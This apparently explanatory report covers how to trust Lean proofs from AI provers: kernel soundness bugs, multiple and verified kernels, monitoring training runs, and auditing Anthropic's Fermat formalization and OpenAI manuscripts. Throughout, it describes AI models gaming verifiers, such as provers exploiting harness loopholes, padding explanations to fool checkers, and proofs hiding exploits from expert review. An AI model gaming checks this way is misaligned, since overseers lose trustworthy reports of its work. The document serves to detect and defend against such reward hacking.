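Adding nanoda to the official kernel increases the computation for Mathlib by about half, and adding nano-lean increases it by about 3%. The extra computation is therefore a poor reason to use only one kernel. However, requiring every kernel to agree can exclude valid proofs, because each added kernel can reject some. For example, lean4lean rejects seven, including a 1.5-gigabyte file named `navier-stokes-euler` that the official kernel and nanoda both accept.

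A perfect score on the invalid proofs doesn't rule out undiscovered bugs. The test made from the Collatz exploit is in the suite because the official kernel once failed it, and the developers have since fixed the fault. Such tests check that old bugs haven't come back. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*, the Arena also can't distinguish a rejection by nanoda from other kinds of failure, so a crash on an invalid proof would count as a correct answer.

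Nine of the 36 entries accept at least one invalid proof. Four of the projects behind them (nanoclo, vow-lean-kernel, lazylean and metalean) accept the same invalid proof, which again involves nested inductive types. These four are written in four different languages, and none of them accepts more than six invalid proofs. If their errors were spread randomly over the tests, the chance that all four would fail the same test would be less than one in a thousand. Unless these projects share code, the likely explanation is that some of Lean's rules are hard to implement and different programmers make mistakes on the same ones.

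There are also fewer distinct programs than entries. The official kernel appears in both a stable and a nightly version, and some other projects have entered the same program twice, compiled in different ways.

### More kernels or a smaller one

De Moura's answer to kernel bugs is to have many kernels. Lean's slides from June 2026 present the independent kernels as one of its strengths and include an open invitation to build another and submit it to the Arena. A second program can recheck a whole Lean proof without knowing how it was found, because Lean keeps the finished proof term and can export it.

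The postmortem on the Collatz case, quoted by skybrian, concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof needed a bug in each of two programs. It adds that users need current versions of both. The Lean FRO promised more testing and more independent kernels. The August bugs mostly support this approach, because nanoda blocked most of the exploits. The exception was the bug that confused proofs with data, where only a third kernel might have caught the bogus proof.

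Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of Isabelle, would rather put less into the kernel. He comes from a tradition that began in the 1970s with Edinburgh LCF, a proof assistant by Robin Milner and colleagues. Its central idea, as Paulson (2025) describes it in *50 years of proof assistants*, is that the programming language has a special type for theorems, and only the kernel can create objects of that type, by applying a rule of inference to axioms or existing theorems. Users can write any program on top of the kernel, but the type checker prevents those programs from creating a theorem in any other way.

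Paulson responded to the false disproof in July 2026 with *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic. He writes that he isn't gloating, because people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too and somebody might find a "new and monstrous" one tomorrow. He objects to how much Lean's kernel has to do. In Isabelle/HOL and the related system HOL Light, inductive types and recursive functions are not built into the kernel. Separate programs build them from simpler objects and prove the facts users need, and each proof goes through the kernel's basic rules. A mistake in such a program normally makes a construction fail, whereas the same mistake in Lean's kernel can let a false theorem pass.

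HOL Light's kernel has about 500 lines, few enough for one person to read closely. Lean's kernel has become more complicated, and Broekhoff (2025) lists "several kernel extensions" among the changes that came with Lean 4.

The bugs of 2026 give Paulson's argument considerable support. The Collatz bug was in the kind of code that HOL Light keeps outside its kernel. The confusion of proofs with data couldn't occur in the same form in HOL Light, because its logic doesn't treat proofs as objects that statements can mention. The missing check for free variables is a more ordinary mistake that a small kernel could also contain.

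A smaller kernel has drawbacks too. Lean's kernel can evaluate recursive functions directly, so it can settle some statements by calculation, whereas HOL Light has to justify each step of the calculation with basic rules. Systems in the LCF tradition also usually discard the proof once they have the theorem, so users who want another program to recheck the steps have to record them separately. Paulson notes that the systems that keep proof terms are the ones that seem to need large kernels, so the design that makes Lean's kernel large also makes independent checking easy.

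For someone training a prover now, checking proofs with several Lean kernels is a more practical defence against kernel bugs than switching to a small kernel for a different logic. This is mainly because most of the formal statements used in training are written in Lean and depend on Mathlib, and the small kernel can't check them. The case for a smaller kernel is stronger for anyone designing a new proof assistant.

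### Kernels with a proof of correctness

Researchers can also try to prove that a kernel has no soundness bugs. The value of such a proof depends on which parts of the system it covers.

Candle, the system that Kumar worked on, is a version of HOL Light with one of the most complete proofs of this kind. Its developers proved, in another proof assistant, that every theorem it produces is valid in higher-order logic. The proof covers the machine code that the processor runs, so it rules out compiler and memory bugs. It still depends on the proof assistant that checked it, the hardware, and an accurate description of how the processor behaves, and Candle can't check Lean proofs.

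MetaRocq contains a type checker for a large part of Rocq's core language, written and verified in Rocq. Its developers proved that the checker accepts exactly the terms that the written typing rules allow. They had to assume that those rules have a property that implies their consistency, because Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. The verified checker leaves out some Rocq features, including the module system. It is also a separate program from the kernel that Rocq users normally run, so its proof couldn't rule out the bugs Stérin found.

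lean4lean is the closest equivalent for Lean. Mario Carneiro wrote it in Lean so that he could prove theorems about it, and it can check the whole of Mathlib, but the proof of its correctness was still unfinished when he described the project. The Collatz bug shows one limit of what anyone had verified by July 2026. lean4lean had the same missing check in its code for inductive types, so no valid proof of that code's soundness could have existed.

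Even a finished proof about lean4lean's source code would assume that Lean compiles and runs that code correctly. The overflowing reference count and the faulty versions of GMP were problems in the software that runs the code, so the proof would not rule them out. nanoda has no correctness proof, but it doesn't run on Lean's runtime, so the overflow didn't affect it. Checking with a second kernel that runs on different software would therefore still be useful even if the first kernel were verified.

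## Watching a training run and auditing a claimed result

A training run produces far more accepted proofs than anyone can read, so its developers have to use statistics and automatic tests to look for cheating. Someone auditing a single published proof can also read the statement closely and ask an expert about the argument.

### Signs that a prover has found a loophole

| Sign | Honest explanation | What to check |
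|---|---|---|
| The success rate jumps | Easier problems, or more attempts at each one | Which problems account for the jump |
| One tactic or lemma spreads across unrelated problems | The prover has learned a useful general tactic | Whether the same text also proves false statements |
| A hard theorem gets a very short proof | Mathlib already contains most of the proof | Which library theorems the proof cites |
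| The proof ignores a hypothesis | The problem gives more information than it needs | Whether the theorem is plausible without the hypothesis |
| The prover proves a statement and its negation | None | The axioms, the harness and the kernel |

In the case Gittis reported, the success rate rose gradually over many rounds before it jumped to 99.83%. Developers can often tell such a jump from real progress by looking at which problems account for it. A prover that is improving usually gains most on problems it already solved occasionally. A trick that works on every theorem succeeds about as often on problems the prover had failed thousands of times as on easy ones.

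A lemma that starts appearing in proofs on unrelated subjects is suspicious, because the lemmas a real proof needs depend on its subject. DeepSeek's small prover kept using facts about infinite cardinals in unrelated problems. A program that counted the library names in each round's accepted proofs would probably have flagged this. It would also flag `simp` and `linarith`, which have legitimate uses in most subjects, so a person would still have to check the results.

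Many valid proofs don't use every hypothesis. An unused hypothesis is a bad sign only if the theorem is clearly false without it. For example, a proof that every prime greater than 2 is odd has to use the condition "greater than 2". If the proof still passes after someone deletes that condition, the harness has accepted a proof that 2 is odd.

Proofs of a statement and its negation together give a proof of `False`, so an axiom, the harness or the kernel must be at fault. But the developers have to negate the whole statement. These two theorems don't contradict each other:

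```lean
example : ∀ n : ℕ, n < 3 ∧ 5 < n → n = 7 := by
  intro n h
  omega

example : ∀ n : ℕ, n < 3 ∧ 5 < n → n ≠ 7 := by
  intro n h
  omega
```

Both theorems are true because no number is smaller than 3 and larger than 5. Negating only the conclusion therefore tests for vacuous statements. The full negation of the first theorem is that some n is smaller than 3, larger than 5 and different from 7. Developers should stop the run if the prover proves this negation.

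### Testing the harness before training

Developers can test a harness by giving it attempts it should reject, and the Lean community has collected many. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, asked what people should expect from such proofs, and Niels Voss replied with a dated list of earlier exploits. In September 2023, Jannis Limperg used a metaprogram to make a proof of `False` that the axiom listing didn't reveal. The next month, Mario Carneiro found a way to hide native evaluation from the same listing. Later entries include the option that switches off the kernel and a kernel bug Carneiro found in May 2025 while developing lean4lean. The test set should also contain valid proofs, since a harness that rejects everything would otherwise pass.

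Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, tried this kind of testing on small checkers for arithmetic answers, requests to software tools and short Python programs. Ray ran generated answers through a deliberately buggy checker and a stricter one, and looked for answers only the buggy one accepted. The buggy checkers accepted 83% of the wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of the wrong tool requests and 56% of the wrong programs.

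Ray then repaired the checkers one step at a time. The first arithmetic checker treated the first number in a response as the answer and accepted 100 of 120 wrong responses. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut that number to 28. A check for contradictory answers caught none of the 28, but a stricter comparison of numbers caught them all. A check that looks sensible may add nothing, so developers need to measure the effect of each repair.

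Ray's simple search found an exploit within two tries in 94 of 100 arithmetic trials and 98 of 100 tool-request trials. These results probably overstate how quickly a prover would find a loophole in Lean, because the search picked from a fixed pool of prepared answers, whereas a prover has to write the exploit itself.

### Planting false statements

Testing the harness against known exploits can't reveal unknown ones. To look for those, developers can mix false statements into the training problems. If the harness accepts a proof of one, the check has failed, whatever trick the prover used.

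Developers can easily make a false statement to plant. In the old miniF2F problem about an expression that is at most 112, for example, changing 112 to 111 makes the theorem false. The developers should then prove the negation in Lean, here by giving three numbers for which the expression equals 112. Otherwise they might plant a true statement by accident and raise a false alarm.

Suppose the prover uses a loophole once in 1,000 attempts. The chance that n attempts all miss it is 0.999ⁿ. For a 95% chance of detection, that has to fall to 0.05:

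n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

Detecting a loophole that the prover uses once in N attempts takes about 3N attempts on false statements. A clean result after 3,000 attempts is therefore fairly good evidence against a one-in-a-thousand loophole, but almost no evidence against a one-in-a-million loophole.

While the developers wait for an alarm, the model also earns rewards by using the loophole on ordinary problems. The next table shows how many rewards it earns this way if the rate stays at one in 1,000.

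| Share of attempts on false statements | Total attempts for 95% detection | False accepts on ordinary problems by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300,000 | about 300 |
| 5% | 60,000 | about 57 |
| 10% | 30,000 | about 27 |

The last column would be the same for a rarer loophole, which takes longer to detect but also earns rewards more slowly. In a real run, the rewards would make use of the loophole more common, so the alarm would come sooner but more of the rewards would be false.

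The harness should give every attempt on a planted statement a reward of 0, even if Lean accepts it. Under Group Relative Policy Optimization, equal rewards for all attempts at a statement provide no learning signal, so the prover wouldn't learn to exploit loopholes only on statements that look true.

This method can't detect misformalization, and it misses tricks that work only on particular theorems.

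Rechecking a random sample of accepted attempts with a stricter tool is another useful control. If 1% of the accepted attempts are false, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. At the 20 seconds per proof that Henrik Böving reported for comparator, checking the sample would take 100 minutes on one processor core. PutnamBench's maintainers use SafeVerify on some of the solutions submitted to their leaderboard, according to Reservoir. A recheck can catch only the loopholes that the stricter tool closes, whereas planting a statement doesn't require a stricter tool.

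### How much harm imperfect checkers do

Most experiments on training with faulty automatic checkers use software tests or rule checkers. None of the experiments described here uses a proof kernel, but they still provide some evidence about which errors matter.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, compared two ways of rewarding the same 1.5-billion-parameter coding model. In one group of runs, a program earned the reward by passing a task's original tests, about three per task, and in the other by passing a separate set of about 105 tests. Each group had five runs of 400 steps on the same 250 tasks, and Zhang fixed the main analysis in advance.

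The weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points but did little harm to the model trained on them. On new tasks, it scored 0.20 points below the model trained on the stricter tests, and the upper confidence limit for the gap was 0.75 points. Zhang audited all 2,821 false accepts and confirmed that about 48% were for programs with real bugs, so the gap wasn't small because the false accepts were harmless quirks of the tests.

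The false accepts didn't become more common as training went on, and the untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs. The model seems to have been rewarded for mistakes it already made, without learning to look for weak tests. Zhang could also predict which tasks had weak tests from sixteen programs per task, sampled before training. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.80 with the false rewards in training. A prover's developers could do the same by sampling attempts and comparing their harness's results with those of a stricter one.

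Zhang also cites Plesner and colleagues, who found that training tolerates random errors in up to 15% of the rewards. This doesn't help much with Lean, because random errors average out, while a harness that accepts a bad proof will usually accept it every time. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, which Zhang also cites, the effects of such repeated errors ranged from slower progress to training collapse. The damage depended more on the pattern of the errors than on their overall rate.

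Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, found much more harm than Zhang. Their model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action by naming the features that decided it, such as the user's role. The rules cover only 124,416 possible situations, so an exact checker can work out which features matter. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against several faulty checkers and used the exact checker to track its true score, which was 0.731 before this training.

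| Checker that gave the reward | Score it reported | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Checks that the named features are enough to settle the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Penalizes missing features but not extra ones | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Checks only the decision | 1.000 | 0.714 |

With the second checker, the model learned to pad its explanations, for example by naming eight features when three decided the result. The last checker failed because almost every attempt earned the full reward, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. A prover with a universal exploit would stall in the same way. If 99.83% of its training attempts passed, all eight attempts would succeed in about 99% of batches.

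Some faulty checkers did little or no damage. With one that mixed up similar features, the true score still reached 0.844 in one run and 0.806 in another. The damage depended mostly on how often a checker ranked the worse of two explanations higher, which Arunkumar and colleagues measured before training. This rate was about 50% for the checker that checked only the decision, 21% for the one that led to padding, and 3% for the one that mixed up similar features. In ten further runs with the checker that led to padding, the model always ended up worse than with the exact checker, but by widely varying amounts.

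The two studies probably disagree because their errors differ in kind. In Zhang's experiment, a wrong program usually passes the tests for one task and is useless for the others. Most misformalized statements are similar, since each has its own fault. But padding works on every problem, as does a loophole in a Lean harness. The evidence therefore suggests that developers should worry more about one universal loophole than about a few percent of bad statements. But this evidence comes from small models and short runs, so a larger prover might also learn to search for bad statements.

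*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes a test that could help with both watching a training run and auditing a claimed result. The models had to find a rule behind a set of examples, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Models trained with automatic checkers often listed the direction of each train instead, and the checker accepted the list. The test also checks the same answer against a logically identical task with different labels, where a real rule still works but a list fails. When the training reward included this test, the shortcut disappeared.

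In Lean, developers could take an accepted proof and check it against a slightly altered statement that they know is false. A valid proof will fail. If the proof still passes, they have found a loophole in the checker and an example of it.

### The order of an audit

Someone checking a published Lean proof can work through five steps:

1. Read the formal statement and every definition it depends on, and compare them with the informal claim.
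2. List the axioms.
3. Rebuild the proof against a trusted copy of the statement, using comparator.
4. Check it with a second, up-to-date kernel.
5. Ask an expert in the subject whether the argument makes sense.

Checking the statement comes first because the later steps can't make up for a wrong one. In the thread Rute started, Timothy Chow considered this much harder for ordinary theorems in a new paper than for famous conjectures. Many people have read the Lean version of the Riemann hypothesis, but an average referee has to work out alone whether the Lean and English versions of a new paper's lemma agree. Definitions outside Mathlib add to the reading. Joseph Myers pointed out that Formal Conjectures had over 4,000 lines of supporting Lean code that wasn't yet in Mathlib.

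An unfamiliar axiom may have an honest purpose, such as assuming a published theorem that would take years to formalize. The result then depends on that theorem. Rute wouldn't rule out such axioms, but thought that every added axiom made a proof "twice as hard to trust".

### Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, a team of Claude agents formalized a version of it in 11 days in August 2026, producing about 13 million lines of Lean.

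The first step of the audit is easy here, because the statement needs only whole numbers, addition and powers. It can be written like this:

```lean
theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b)
    (hc : 0 < c) (hn : 2 < n) : a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem relies on many definitions of advanced objects, such as modular curves. None of them appears in the theorem's statement, so a mistake in one can't change what the theorem means. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a person wrote the one-line statement, and the project also derives Mathlib's version of the theorem from it.

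The same code would fail the first step if someone cited it as a formalization of the general theorems of Mazur, Ribet and others. It contains theorems named after them, but only in the restricted forms that this proof needs, and the project's documentation warns against such citations.

Listing the axioms took more work. The agents used Prove2Me, a platform that checks each theorem separately and takes the theorems it depends on as given. When the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved, nobody had yet checked the proof as a whole. Someone also has to rule out circular reasoning, in which theorem A depends on B and B depends on A, on such a platform. One of the agents told the team that the honest description at that point was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

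Over the next two days, the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems and then built them as a single Lean project. Proofs within a single project can't be circular, because a Lean theorem can use only what Lean has already accepted. The build would have failed if the final theorem had depended on a placeholder or on any axiom besides Lean's three standard ones.

Anthropic then ran comparator with a reference file that imports only Mathlib. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalize the theorem, reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that he compiled the code and ran comparator himself, and that the code passed. Few people could repeat this check, because a full build takes almost six hours on a machine with 96 cores and 512 GB of memory. Anthropic gave Buzzard access to a large machine.

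For the fourth step, Anthropic used nanoda, which accepted every declaration. The team had modified nanoda to make it faster. It published the changes and says they don't affect the rules for accepting a proof. The agents finished on 17 August, four days before Lean's developers fixed three more soundness bugs, one of which was also in nanoda. Anyone repeating the audit should make sure both kernels include the fixes.

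Buzzard says the argument follows Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's 1995 exposition of the proof, and he thinks it adds nothing to the early literature. The new argument works only for prime exponents of 17 and above, he says, but an earlier Lean project had already proved the theorem for all odd "regular" primes. These include every odd prime below 37, so the smaller exponents are covered. He was 99.9% sure of the theorem beforehand, and says the formalization tells mathematicians essentially nothing new about it.

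This is good evidence that the proof is real, but nobody has read all of it. The published files have no comments and many machine-generated names, and the documentation says that the work "has not been refereed as mathematics". An agent with an exploit could have used it in one difficult lemma, and an expert who read only the outline wouldn't notice. The two kernels are the main protection against that.

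An auditor could also look for the same signs as in a training run. On the tenth day, the agents finished a step in just over two hours after estimating it would take weeks. One agent wrote that one of its earlier proofs already contained the hard part. This sort of lemma deserves a closer look, even though the proof the agent submitted was 7,300 lines long and doesn't look like a quick trick.

The agents also reviewed each other's statements. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about. Such a lemma can waste time but doesn't threaten the final theorem.

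### OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts

Checking OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts, which include Lean proofs, can be only partly automated. A program can list the axioms and run comparator and a second kernel on any number of proofs. But each manuscript has its own theorem, so someone has to compare each formal statement with the English one.

The auditor should also ask who wrote each statement. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used one that Formal Conjectures had already published, but some results have no earlier statement to use. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which OpenAI released in August, presents results that either solve a long-standing problem or make substantial progress on one. A partial result is usually a new theorem, so there is unlikely to be an older Lean statement to compare it with. If the same model wrote the manuscript, the Lean statement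 and the proof, an expert's reading of the statement is the only independent check on its meaning. A manuscript without a Lean proof can only be refereed in the ordinary way.

### The wager on fooling experts

Max von Hippel's September 2026 bet with his co-author is about whether a flawed AI proof that passes comparator can fool experienced Lean programmers for at least 48 hours. A subtly wrong statement also counts as a flaw.

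Von Hippel doubts, from his experience in computer security, that people will catch every model that cheats. Attackers have found methods that designers never considered, such as Rowhammer, which exploits the physics of memory chips. He can imagine an innocent-looking tactic that corrupts memory in a similar way. People are also bad at working out what deliberately obscure code does.

His co-author thinks the commands for interfering with Lean are few and distinctive, so a text search can often find them. Even code in a style no human would use has to call them. He also hopes that better defences will stop a bad proof before it reaches the experts. Those defences include a verified sandbox, a verified kernel, and a tool that translates Lean's complicated inductive types into simpler ones and checks the result.

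He admits that he gave little attention to wrong statements, and these may be von Hippel's best chance. Searching for suspicious commands doesn't help if the code contains no tricks but proves the wrong theorem. Experts would probably notice an error in a statement as short as Fermat's within hours, but an error in a new research result with pages of definitions could take much longer to find. After Wiles announced his first proof in 1993, several mathematicians checked it intensively, and it took two months for one of them to find the gap.

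The bet is still open. Ramana Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture predates the bet and wouldn't have won it for von Hippel, who acknowledges that all its reviewers, including Claude, could tell it was cheating.
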